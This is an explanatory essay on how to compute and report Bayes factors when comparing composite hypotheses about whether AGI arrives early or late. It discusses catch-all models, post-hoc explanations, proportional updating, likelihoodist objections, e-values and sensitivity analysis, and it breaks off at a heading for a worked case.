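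For this reason, *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) treats these prior weights as no less important than the likelihoods. It recommends basing the weights on earlier data or theory, and says that strictly they should not depend on the data under test. Stating them before seeing those data is one way to ensure this.

Two forecasters may reasonably begin with different weights, and may then disagree about whether a result favours early AGI at all. But neither may go back and replace their starting weights because of the answer those weights produce. Titelbaum points out that this would violate Bayesian updating, even for those who think several starting points are reasonable. The old probabilities and the evidence fully determine the new ones.

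### Comparing a view with its weakest rival

A common mistake is to treat one model as the whole opposing hypothesis. For example, someone who expects AGI soon might compare that view with the claim that AI has already "hit a wall", which is easy to refute.

Suppose the short hypothesis gave an observation a probability of 70%. The long hypothesis puts half its weight on models that gave it 5% and half on models that gave it 65%, so its average is 35% and the likelihood ratio is 2. Using only the models that gave it 5% would produce a ratio of 14, which looks like strong evidence but mostly results from leaving out the other half of the long hypothesis.

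The philosopher Deborah Mayo warns in her blog post *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) that a likelihood ratio always depends on the chosen alternative. It can favour a hypothesis over a bad rival even when there is no good evidence for either.

People sometimes judge a whole hypothesis by its weakest model, partly because that model tends to make the clearest predictions. But the model may already have failed. A slow scenario in which AI agents disappoint everybody had some weight in early 2025 but has very little now, so another successful agent barely changes the probability of the long hypothesis as a whole. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat a missed date in *AI 2027* as a refutation of every path to AGI by 2030.

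### Models added after the event

Forecasters sometimes think of a new model only after a surprising result. Suppose an observation had a probability of 80% under the short hypothesis and 20% under the long one, a ratio of 4. After the observation, someone who expects late AGI proposes a model in which AI was always going to succeed at this task but will fail at most others. Under this model, the observation had a probability of 95%.

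If the new model gets half of the long hypothesis's weight, the average under that hypothesis rises to about 58% and the ratio falls to 1.4. If it gets a twentieth, the average is only 24% and the ratio is still 3.4. You can make almost any observation look neutral by giving enough weight to a model designed to explain it.

The new model may have only the weight it deserved before the observation. This is usually small, because many other stories would have explained other results just as well. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows how misleading it can be to ignore this, using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After ten tosses, somebody proposes that this exact sequence was bound to happen. The true hypothesis gave a typical sequence, with nine heads, a probability of about 4%, while the new one gives it 100%. The new hypothesis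 can therefore start with a probability of 1 in 200 and still end up above 10%. After a hundred tosses, it could do so from a starting probability of one in a quadrillion.

But even 1 in 200 was probably too high. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, and before the tosses there was no reason to expect this one. If the weight had been split equally among stories about each sequence, the stories together would have given the actual result a probability of about 0.1%. The result would then favour the true hypothesis over the stories by about 40 to 1.

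Similarly, a person explaining why AI succeeded at one task should ask how they would have explained success at a different one. A model published before the result needs no such discount. The view that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check is several years old, so it keeps the weight it already had when someone uses it to explain a new record in mathematics. The discount also applies when people who expect early AGI attribute a disappointing year to a temporary obstacle that nobody had mentioned before.

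A forecaster has to set aside some probability in advance for new models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors had counted among the unlisted causes of their patients' symptoms and can now list separately. Sterkenburg and de Heide treat the probability of such unlisted explanations as a limited reserve. If a forecaster reserves 20% and the first new model takes 5%, only 15% is left for all later models.

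Philosophers disagree about whether a new model should also get credit for the result that inspired it. In the example with a ratio of 4, a new model that starts with 5% of the long hypothesis's weight has 20% of it once we count the observation. Some accept this increase because old evidence can support a new theory. Others call it double counting because people had already used the result to come up with the model and, presumably, to set its starting probability.

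Sterkenburg and de Heide give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past data. They assume that it predicted those data exactly as well as the forecaster's existing mixture of hypotheses did. The new model then keeps its 5% until new data arrive, and the ratio for the old observation stays at 4. They do this because an endless supply of false hypotheses could otherwise keep a forecaster from settling on the truth. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but new hypotheses that predict tails on the next toss keep arriving and each gets more than a tenth of the probability, the forecaster will keep overestimating the chance of tails.

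Their rule seems too strict for a model that explains many old results at once. It is still a sensible default for AI, because commentators offer new explanations after every major release and it is hard to judge afterwards how much weight each one deserved.

### The catch-all

Even without any new models, a forecaster should leave some of each hypothesis for explanations that nobody has written down. Suppose the listed models give an observation an average probability of 0.4 under the short hypothesis and 0.1 under the long one, a ratio of 4. Now reserve a fifth of each hypothesis for a catch-all, and suppose that the observation has a probability of 0.25 under both catch-alls:

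- short: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.37
- long: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13

The ratio falls to 2.8. The effect is much larger when the listed models make an observation look almost impossible, as the last column shows:

| Share reserved in each hypothesis | Ratio if the listed models give 0.4 and 0.1 | Ratio if they give 0.4 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 400 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 7.3 |
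| 40% | 2.1 | 3.4 |

A ratio of 400 therefore requires near certainty that the list of models is complete, as well as confidence in what the models predict. If a fifth of the weight in each hypothesis is reserved for unlisted models, the ratio cannot exceed 7.4, even if every listed model in the long hypothesis gives the observation zero probability.

The catch-all's weight can differ between the two hypotheses, because it is calculated with the same formula as any other model's. Suppose the forecaster with models A, B and C reserves 20% of her probability for unlisted explanations and reduces the other three in proportion. If an unlisted explanation is correct, she thinks the probability of AGI by 2030 is 15%, and the probability of AGI after 2040 or never is 55%. The catch-all then has 10% of the weight in the short hypothesis and 29% in the long one. That difference seems reasonable, because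 an unknown obstacle could delay AGI for any length of time, while an unknown route to AGI by 2030 would have to turn up very soon.

### Does a catch-all predict anything?

The probability of 0.25 in these calculations is hard to justify. Titelbaum gives the example of general relativity, which predicts the results of experiments, while "general relativity is false" covers every other possible theory of gravity and gives no clear prediction. If scientists know that one of a few specific theories must be true, they can use the predictions of the others. Nobody has such a complete list for AI progress.

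Statisticians debated this problem in a discussion published in 1962, which Mayo's post reproduces. Barnard argued that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

Leonard Savage replied that adding "something else" always completes the list. He thought people can have a probability in mind for the data under this catch-all, though an especially vague one. He considered the catch-all workable as long as one believes that "something else" is rather improbable. As an example of why it is needed, he noted that asking for the melting point of the element californium assumes it has one, when it might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass.

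Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if the true hypothesis is "something else". He said nobody knows, because data have a probability only under a well-defined hypothesis.

Dennis Lindley preferred to leave the catch-all out of the calculation. A statistician can report what follows if one of the listed hypotheses is true, and add a new hypothesis when somebody proposes it. Barnard objected that results based on different lists are not comparable. Two people, each with a different penny, might both conclude that theirs has a one in three chance of being fair. If they considered different alternatives, there is no reason to act on the two figures in the same way.

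Savage's condition is hard to meet for AGI, since few forecasters can honestly call an unlisted explanation very improbable. Lindley's approach works for two people who use the same list of models. But if their lists differ and both report a ratio of 4, Barnard's objection applies, and their evidence may not be equally strong.

We can often avoid choosing a probability for the catch-all by trying every possible value. If the listed models give the observation a probability of 0.4 under the short hypothesis and 0.1 under the long one, and a fifth of each hypothesis is held in reserve, the likelihood ratio is lowest when the observation is impossible under the short hypothesis's catch-all and certain under the long one's. The ratio is then 0.32/0.28, or 1.1. In the opposite case it is 0.52/0.08, or 6.5. So the observation favours early AGI whatever probabilities we assign under the catch-alls,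 but we can't say how strongly. This holds until the reserve reaches about 23% of each hypothesis. Above that, even the direction of the evidence depends on what we assume about explanations nobody has thought of.

### Where the probability goes when evidence rules something out

Evidence against one model raises the probability of the others, but not always in proportion. Forecasters disputed this point after Daniel Kokotajlo published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) in 2016, so a company could have used 10^35 operations to train a system like GPT-3 instead of 10^23.

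Kokotajlo described five things researchers might have built, including a single system trained on 30,000 computer games and a virtual world in which intelligent creatures evolve. He gave a 90% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would have appeared by the end of 2020.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model at the time implied a probability of about 50%. It started with a distribution over how much computing power it would take to build transformative AI with 2020 knowledge, and then allowed for faster computers and better algorithms. Kokotajlo estimated that a person who answered 80% but otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

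Nobody expected computing power to grow by 12 OOMs soon. The argument therefore works only if some of the added probability goes to much smaller increases, such as 6 OOMs. In the discussion of *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, one reviewer objected that showing how to build something for 10^12 dollars is no evidence about whether 10^6 would be enough.

Kokotajlo replied with the example of a bridge near his home town. Someone who has no idea how much steel it needs might consider anything from a hundred to a billion tons. After learning that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons, that person should rule out the highest figures and keep the relative odds of the rest. He argued that ruling out "more than 12 OOMs" should likewise raise the probability of every smaller amount in proportion.

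Another participant replied with an example involving two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If the first lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if the second lands tails. The scores have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. The second coin is independent of the first, so the probability of scoring 1 should still be 50%, and all the probability from 3 should go to 2. Raising the probabilities of 1 and 2 in proportion would wrongly give 67% and 33%.

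Kokotajlo pointed out that seeing that the second coin landed heads also rules out half of the ways to score 1, the ones where it landed tails, which is why the simple method fails. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* explains that, in general, raising the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in proportion is right only if the observation was equally probable under each of them. Here, the second coin had a 50% chance of landing heads if the score is 1 and a 100% chance if the score is 2.

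You could also have learned that the score is not 3 by asking a truthful friend, "Is the score 3?", and hearing "no", but then the answer would be different. The friend would be certain to say "no" whether the score was 1 or 2, so 67% and 33% would be right.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and a host who knows where the car is opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the others, so he had a 50% chance of opening door 3. If it is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. The contestant originally thought all the doors equally likely, but should now think the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1.

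*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which somebody rolls a die and reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", choosing at random when both are true. A 1 or a 2 always leads to the report "1 to 4", while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time. The correct probabilities after this report are therefore 33% each for 1 and 2, and 17% each for 3 and 4, rather than 25% for each number.

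An author's choice of what to write about matters for the same reason. Kokotajlo admitted that writing about 12 OOMs instead of 6 was a hint that 6 might not be enough, since he could otherwise have made the case for 6, but he said he had other reasons for choosing 12.

The disagreement about computing power therefore comes down to how probable a convincing argument for 12 OOMs was in each case. With invented starting probabilities, two possible answers are:

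| Computing power needed | Before the argument | After, if it was equally probable in the first two cases | After, if it was half as probable in the first case as in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 OOMs more | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 OOMs more | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| Over 12 OOMs more | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The third column follows Kokotajlo's reasoning and the last follows the reviewer's. Kokotajlo suggested how the last column could be right. Transformative AI might need at most 6 OOMs if researchers soon have new ideas, and 7 to 12 if they don't but current methods keep improving with scale. If these two conditions are independent, evidence that current methods keep improving with scale doesn't change the probability that researchers will soon have new ideas.

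But he did not accept that description. He thought current methods might succeed at any level from 1 OOM upwards, in which case evidence that they scale also supports the smaller amounts. He also found it overconfident to put 60% on the range from 7 to 12 OOMs and then have the probability drop sharply at 13. He suggested that someone who gave 80% to 12 OOMs being enough should give at least 25% to 6 being enough, a minimum that lies between the two columns.

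The participant who had proposed the coin example also expected an answer in between. He guessed that about 80% of his probability for needing fewer than 4 OOMs came from unexpected combinations of effects, which Kokotajlo's argument did not cover, and the other 20% from straightforward scaling. If the argument raised only the scaling part by 60%, a probability of 10% would rise to about 11%, not 16%.

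The coin example shows that raising probabilities in proportion needs a justification, and in the bridge example there is one. Kokotajlo's argument was mainly about scaling up known methods. It should therefore have raised the probability that the smaller amounts would suffice, but probably less than proportionally for anyone who expected them to suffice only because of new ideas.

The same choice arises with models A, B and C. Suppose researchers find that today's AI was not missing any ingredient, which rules out C. The probability of AGI by 2030 then rises from 34% to 43% if this finding was equally probable under A and B, or to 52% if it was twice as probable under A as under B. A forecaster who had recorded only her probabilities for the three periods could not have calculated either figure. Similarly, one of the reviewers told Kokotajlo that combining several routes to transformative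 AI into a single distribution over dates loses the information needed to update it properly.

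## How averaging moves the ratio towards one or away from it

The forecaster with models A (AI speeds up research), B (inputs slow) and C (a missing ingredient) can now compare early and late AGI. Suppose the observation is that, by the end of 2027, METR's staff find at least one AI-designed test of AI useful. Designing a useful test takes judgement, so she gives the observation a probability of 0.6 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.1 under C.

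If she took A as the typical story of early AGI and C as the typical story of late AGI, she would divide 0.6 by 0.1 and get a likelihood ratio of 6. When she includes all three models in both hypotheses, the ratio is 2.9.

### The formula

Let p be the probability that a model gives to the observation. Each hypothesis's likelihood is a weighted sum over the models:

likelihood under short = sum of (short weight × p)

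likelihood under long = sum of (long weight × p)

| Model | p | Short weight | Long weight | Short weight × p | Long weight × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI speeds up research | 0.6 | 0.726 | 0.053 | 0.4356 | 0.0316 |
| B: inputs slow | 0.2 | 0.237 | 0.421 | 0.0474 | 0.0842 |
| C: missing ingredient | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.526 | 0.0037 | 0.0526 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0.4867 | 0.1684 |

Dividing 0.4867 by 0.1684 gives 2.9. Statisticians call such a ratio of averages a Bayes factor. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to assess whether a set of studies shows a real effect when nobody knows if the effect varies between studies. Two of the paper's four models include an effect and two don't, so it divides the weighted sum for one pair by the weighted sum for the other.

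Subtracting one from the ratio shows where it comes from:

ratio − 1 = sum of ((short weight − long weight) × p) ÷ likelihood under long

The differences between the weights are +0.673 for A, −0.184 for B and −0.489 for C. They always sum to zero, because the weights within each hypothesis sum to one. If every model gives the observation the same probability, the positive and negative terms cancel and the ratio is one. The ratio is also one if both hypotheses have the same weights.

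The terms can cancel even when the weights differ and the models disagree. Suppose we observe that growth in spending on AI chips slows sharply before 2029, and that this observation has a probability of 0.40 under A, 0.93 under B and 0.20 under C. Both hypotheses then give it a probability of about 0.52. The observation is strong evidence for B, but B's extra weight in the long hypothesis happens to balance A's extra weight in the short one. The ratio differs from one only if the models that predicted the observation best have, on balance, more weight in one hypothesis than in the other.

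### How large the ratio can get

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020) show this for likelihoods in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, and note that the average reaches either limit only if all the weight is on one case. The ratio is therefore at most the largest p divided by the smallest, and at least the smallest divided by the largest. For the METR observation, the ratio must lie between 1/6 and 6, whatever weights are chosen.

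The weights also limit the ratio. Model A has 13.8 times as much weight in the short hypothesis as in the long one, and neither of the other models has a higher ratio. Even proof that model A is correct would therefore favour early AGI by only 13.8 to 1, because AGI could still come late under A. Proof that model C is correct would favour late AGI by about 14 to 1. A forecaster who reports a ratio of 50 from these three models has made a mistake.

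### When the date matters as well as the model

The formula assumes that once the model is known, the date of AGI doesn't change the probability of the observation. Under model A, for example, the probability of the METR observation must be 0.6 whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2045.

This fails if a model has versions that lead to different dates, as A does. Suppose the METR observation has a probability of 0.70 under A's fast version, in which doublings get easier, and 0.35 under its slow one. The average, weighted by how probable the forecaster finds each version, is still 0.6. But if A is correct and AGI arrives by 2030, the fast version is probably the true one, and the probability of the observation rises to 0.67. If A is correct and AGI arrives after 2040, it falls to 0.40. With these figures the ratio is 3.4 instead of 2.9.

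I. J. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* gives a more general formula, in which the probability of the evidence can depend on both the model and the hypothesis. Separate rows for the fast and slow versions give the same result.

Separate rows don't help with observations that come very close to AGI. If AGI means the SAR and a company replaces all its human researchers with AI in 2029, the long hypothesis is false whichever model is correct.

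### Towards one: the same models on both sides

The ratio falls from 6 to 2.9 partly because the average for the short hypothesis is 0.49 instead of 0.6, as B and C have 27% of the weight. The long hypothesis contributes more to the fall, because its average is 0.17 instead of 0.1, and B supplies half of that. Model A has only 5% of the weight in the long hypothesis but supplies 19% of its likelihood.

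Turing found a simple rule for this kind of dilution, which Good's list includes. Suppose one model in a hypothesis made the observation f times as probable as the rival hypothesis did, while the rest of the hypothesis made it exactly as probable as the rival did. If the model has weight w, the ratio is:

w × f + (1 − w)

A model with a fifth of the weight and a factor of 6 thus gives a ratio of only 2.

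Given the weights, the averaged ratio of 2.9 is correct, not a cautious version of a true ratio of 6. If the forecaster's probabilities held exactly across 10,000 worlds, AGI would arrive by 2030 in 3,375 of them and after 2040 or never in 3,325. The METR observation would occur in about 1,640 of the early worlds and 560 of the late ones. AGI would be early in 75% of these roughly 2,200 worlds, whereas a forecaster who used a ratio of 6 would wrongly expect 86%. Averaging pulls the ratio towards one only in comparison with a ratio calculated from two single stories.

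### Away from one: a minority model

Averaging can also reveal evidence that a comparison of two typical stories misses. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete grows a hundredfold within six months. If this had a probability of 0.02 under both the typical story of early AGI and the typical story of late AGI, comparing those two stories gives a ratio of one.

Now add a model in which AI research suddenly accelerates, which gave the jump a probability of 0.9. It has 10% of the weight in the short hypothesis but only 0.5% in the long one, because AGI would rarely take until 2040 after such an acceleration:

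- short: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108
- long: 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0244

The ratio is 4.4. The minority model supplies 83% of the likelihood under the short hypothesis, even though its prior weight was only a tenth. People with typical views on both sides would be equally surprised by the jump, and could wrongly conclude that it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

The less probable the jump was under the typical stories, the more the minority model affects the ratio. If the jump's probability under those stories had been 0.002 instead of 0.02, the ratio would be 14. The ratio can't exceed 20, since the minority model has 20 times as much weight in the short hypothesis as in the long one.

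The result depends heavily on the 0.5%. If the minority model had 5% of the long hypothesis, the ratio would fall to 1.7.

### A change of direction

Averaging can also move the ratio to the other side of one. Suppose the United States and China open formal talks by the end of 2028 on limiting the computing power used to train AI. A commentator might reason that governments negotiate about a technology only when it is advancing fast. If the probability of talks is 0.3 given early AGI and 0.2 given the typical story of late AGI, in which the technology disappoints, the talks favour early AGI by 1.5 to 1.

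But AGI may also come late because governments hold it back. Suppose that model has 30% of the weight in the long hypothesis. The talks have a probability of 0.9 under that model, 0.2 under the rest of the long hypothesis, and 0.3 under every model in the short hypothesis. The long hypothesis's average is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.41. The ratio is 0.3/0.41, or 0.73, so the talks favour late AGI.

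The talks switch from supporting one hypothesis to supporting the other when the slowdown model makes up one-seventh, or about 14%, of the long hypothesis's probability. Two people who agree on every other probability in the example could therefore disagree about which hypothesis the talks support if one gives the slowdown model 10% and the other gives it 20%.

The probabilities should be averaged before they are divided. The ratio for early AGI against the disappointing story is 1.5, and the ratio for early AGI against the slowdown is 0.33. Averaging these ratios with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1.15, which is above one when it should be below.

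### A different rival

The METR observation has a ratio of 2.9 when the rival is AGI after 2040 or never. The rival "AGI does not arrive by 2030" also includes AGI between 2030 and 2040. The three models' weights for that decade follow from the same judgements as their other weights, and the observation has a probability of 0.29 if AGI arrives then. The average probability across all outcomes other than AGI by 2030 is 0.23, so the ratio falls to 2.1.

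The lower figure is the right one for updating the probability of AGI by 2030. The forecaster started at 34%, or odds of about 0.51 to 1. Multiplying by 2.1 gives odds of 1.09 to 1, or 52%. If she had multiplied by 2.9, she would have reached 60%.

### A second observation counts for less

Suppose METR's exercise succeeds, and later another observation occurs with the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If any one of the models is correct, the two observations are independent. The forecaster still can't multiply 2.9 by 2.9, because the first observation changed the weights:

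| Model | Short weight before | Short weight after | Long weight before | Long weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.053 | 0.188 |
| B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.421 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.313 |

Each new weight is the old weight times p, divided by the hypothesis's likelihood. A now has 19% of the weight within the long hypothesis, so the long hypothesis gives the second observation a higher probability than it gave the first. The second ratio is 0.557/0.244, or 2.3. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.6, whereas squaring the first would give 8.3.

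The difference grows as similar observations accumulate:

| Number of observations | Ratio for the latest one | All of them together | Multiplying 2.9 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 12.5 | 70 |

The third column approaches 13.8, the limit set by A's weights. By the fourth observation, the forecaster is almost sure that A is correct, so more evidence for A barely changes her view of when AGI will arrive. To learn more about the timing, she would need observations that distinguish the fast version of A from the slow one. Someone who has counted every impressive result of the past two years as fresh evidence for early AGI has probably made the mistake shown in the last column.

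Multiplying ratios requires observations that are independent given each hypothesis. Good's *Weight of Evidence* notes that this usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, but neither date hypothesis is simple.

Failing to update the weights can also make the evidence look too weak. In *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018) reanalysed two experiments on whether great apes anticipate what a person with a false belief will do. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place the person would wrongly go to. In the second, 17 of 22 did. The reanalysis compared pure chance with a composite hypothesis that gave equal weight to every rate of correct first looks from 0 to 100%. The first result favoured the composite hypothesis by only 1.15 to 1, but shifted its weight towards rates above one half. With the updated weights, the second result favoured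 it by 16.4 to 1, which made the combined ratio about 19 to 1. If the second experiment is analysed with equal weights instead, its ratio is only 6.9 to 1 and the combined ratio is about 8 to 1.

The product can even favour the wrong hypothesis. *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a post on the statistics blog *Bayesian Spectacles*, gives an example in which five successes in five attempts favour the same kind of composite hypothesis over chance by 5.33 to 1. Five failures in five attempts, taken alone, would favour it equally. Multiplying the two ratios gives 28 to 1 against chance. But the ten attempts together favour chance by 2.71 to 1, because five successes and five failures are just what chance predicts.

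### The objection to averaging

Likelihoodists are statisticians who want to measure evidence by likelihoods alone. Many of them reject the weighted average because it depends on prior opinions. Vieland (2016) explains in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* that they instead compare the cases within a composite hypothesis one at a time.

Two heads in ten tosses favour a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads over a fair coin by 6.9 to 1, and a coin with a 0.1 probability of heads over a fair coin by 4.4 to 1. In the same way, the METR observation favours A over B by 3 to 1, B over C by 2 to 1, and A over C by 6 to 1. People who disagree about the weights can accept all of these figures, but none of them is a ratio between early and late AGI.

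To compare composite hypotheses directly without weights, Zhang starts from two premises. First, if the worst version of one hypothesis predicted the data better than the best version of another, the data support the first hypothesis. Second, if the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support any wider hypothesis that follows from the narrow one over that rival. Together these imply that hypotheses should be compared by their best versions, meaning the ones that gave the data the highest probability. Zhang also proposes using the ratio of these two probabilities as the strength of the evidence, but admits that this doesn't follow from the premises.

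In one of Zhang's examples, nine of 17 patients respond to a new treatment, while the standard treatment works for about 20%. The best case for "more than 20%" is a success rate of 9/17, and the best case for "20% or less" is exactly 20%. Comparing these best cases gives a ratio of 91. Averaging gives about 270 if all the rates within each hypothesis have equal weight, but 33 if all the weight within "20% or less" is on exactly 20%. The likelihoodists' complaint is therefore serious, because the strength of the evidence from the same 17 patients can depend heavily on weights that don't come from the trial.

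### What best cases imply about AGI

Zhang's rule gives very different answers in the AGI examples:

| Observation | Typical stories | Weighted averages | Best cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds an AI-designed test useful | 6 | 2.9 | 1 |
| AI's task length grows a hundredfold | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| The US and China open talks | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The METR observation has a best-case ratio of exactly one because both hypotheses contain model A. A's weight, which is 73% in one hypothesis and 5% in the other, doesn't affect this ratio. As long as the two hypotheses contain the same three models, every observation will have a best-case ratio of one, including four successes in a row. In the example of the talks, the slowdown model represents the entire long hypothesis although it has only 30% of the weight.

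A likelihoodist could try to rescue the comparison by splitting A into its versions and dropping those with very little weight, but that requires a judgement about weights, which the rule was supposed to avoid. The fast version has less than 1% of the long hypothesis's weight. Dropping it from the long hypothesis leaves the slow version, at 0.35, as that hypothesis's best case. The short hypothesis's best case is the fast version, at 0.70, so the ratio is 2.

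The main argument for comparing best cases is logical. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, points out that such a comparison can never support a hypothesis over one of its logical consequences. Averages lack this consistency. Suppose the slowdown model has only 10% of the probability within the long hypothesis, so that the average probability of the talks under late AGI is 0.27. The talks then favour "late AGI because of a slowdown" over early AGI by 3 to 1, but favour early AGI over late AGI by 1.1 to 1. This violates Zhang's second premise, because "late AGI because of a slowdown" implies late AGI.

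The conflict disappears if the ratio measures a change in belief. The talks make a slowdown much more probable and the disappointing story less probable, but the disappointing story has nine times the weight. Late AGI as a whole can therefore become less probable relative to early AGI while one part of it becomes more probable. The probability of late AGI never falls below the probability of late AGI caused by a slowdown, so the beliefs stay consistent. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, accepts that probabilities are consistent in this way and that a ratio of best cases can differ markedly from the change in odds.

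Bickel's paper proves that the ratio of best cases is the only measure that is logically consistent and equal to a change in odds. But the second property is weaker than it sounds, because the measure only has to equal the change in odds for some choice of prior probabilities. The proof chooses priors that put all of each hypothesis's weight on the version that turned out to fit best. No forecaster could have held those priors, because they depend on the result. So comparing best cases also involves weights, and those weights come from the same data that the comparison is supposed to evaluate.

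### What averaging adds

Llorente and colleagues split an average likelihood into the likelihood of the best case and a factor between zero and one that measures how much of the hypothesis's weight was on versions that predicted the data well. They call this the Occam factor because it penalises a hypothesis that could have accommodated almost anything. For the METR observation, the best case is 0.6 under both hypotheses, so comparing only the best cases would give a ratio of one. The Occam factor is 0.81 for the short hypothesis and 0.28 for the long one, which gives a ratio of 2.9 in favour of the short hypothesis.

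The penalty also applies to explanations made to fit a result. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, discusses Royall's example of drawing an ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. The draw favours a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1. Averaging with equal weights over all 52 kinds of trick deck, one for each card, lowers the ratio to one.

Mayo doesn't think prior probabilities solve the problem. A hypothesis built to fit the data may be quite plausible, but she wants an account of evidence to treat it differently from a hypothesis stated in advance. She therefore looks at how often a method would lead to wrong conclusions. Her point applies to AI forecasts because careful averaging can't help if the forecaster looked through fifty benchmarks and reported the one with the highest ratio.

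Vieland, who sides with the likelihoodists, criticises best-case ratios. When the rival is a single value, such as a fair coin, a best-case ratio can't fall below one, so it can never favour the rival. After five heads in ten tosses, for example, the best version of "biased towards tails" is a coin that is almost fair, and the ratio is about one. Averaging over every bias towards tails with equal weights gives a ratio of 0.37, which favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. Vieland also objects that best-case ratios rise with the number of adjustable quantities and can't be multiplied across data sets. Averaged ratios can be multiplied, but only if the weights are updated after each data set.

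In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) put forward the e-value, a newer measure that can handle composite hypotheses. An e-value must have an expected value of at most one under every version of the rival hypothesis. The averaged ratio meets this standard for the long hypothesis as a whole, but not for every version of it. The ratio is 2.9 if the METR observation occurs and 0.62 if it doesn't. If model A is correct and AGI comes late, the observation has a probability of 0.6, so the ratio's expected value is 2. The evidence would then tend to favour early AGI, and would mislead forecasters for years even if they updated correctly.

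An e-value would protect them from misleading evidence, but in this example, like the comparison of best cases, it would provide hardly any evidence at all. If its expected value is at most one under A, B and C separately, it is also at most one under the short hypothesis, which consists of the same three models. So nobody could expect the e-value to rise, even if AGI were about to arrive.

Anyone who has to decide what to believe about AGI seems to have a decisive reason to average. In *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, the philosopher Greg Gandenberger argues that likelihoodist methods assess data as evidence but give no guidance for belief or action. A forecaster who wants to revise a probability needs to know how much to multiply the odds by, and for a composite hypothesis that factor depends on the weights.

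### Reporting the ratio for a range of weights

Even if one accepts the average, one can still object that the weights are uncertain. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, is pessimistic about Bayes factors because of the weights' lasting influence, although he is a Bayesian. He prefers to estimate how much each model contributes to a mixture of them.

A common response is sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the ratio with other reasonable weights. Bartoš and colleagues, who note that guidelines for reporting Bayesian results regularly recommend it, ask whether a modest change in the weights would change the conclusion, and how large a change it would take. A spreadsheet is enough for three progress models, but in complex statistical models each recalculation can take hours or days. Their paper offers a way to get the whole range of results from one extra calculation.

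The weights depend on how probable each model is and on when AGI arrives if it is correct, so it makes sense to vary those judgements instead of the weights themselves. For the METR observation, the results are:

| Change to the forecaster's judgements | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| Model A has a probability of 20%, not 35% | 2.7 |
| Model A has a probability of 50% | 2.8 |
| Under A, AGI after 2040 or never has a chance of 1%, not 5% | 3.3 |
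| Under A, that chance is 20% | 2.1 |
| Under B, AGI by 2030 has a chance of 5%, not 20% | 3.3 |
| Under B, that chance is 40% | 2.6 |
| Under both A and B, AGI by 2030 has a chance of 40%; under A, late AGI has 20% | 1.7 |

Within this range, the probability that AI will speed up AI research hardly affects the ratio, though forecasters argue about it a great deal, because a higher probability for A raises its weight in both hypotheses. The chance of late AGI if A is correct matters much more, and people rarely discuss it.

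She could report the result as "2.9, and between 1.7 and 3.3 for the other judgements I considered". The observation favours early AGI throughout that range. For the talks between the United States and China, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.73 as the slowdown model's share of the long hypothesis rises from 10% to 30%. If any share in that range is reasonable, she should report that the direction of the evidence is unknown.

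She should choose the range before the result is known, for the same reason she should choose the weights then. The range covers only the weights, but the ratio also depends on the probability of the METR observation under A. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the ratio would be 2.2, and at 0.8 it would be 3.5.

The range can also be narrow when every model on the list is poor. Robert points out that Bayes factors can't show that all the models under comparison fit badly. If A, B and C had given an observation probabilities of 0.006, 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio would again be 2.9, with the same range. But when an observation is nearly impossible under all three models, the forecaster should suspect that none of them is right and move weight to the catch-all. If she publishes each model's probability for the observation along with the ratio, readers can see how well the models predicted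 it and apply their own weights.

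## A worked case: METR's November 2026 finding on AI research speed

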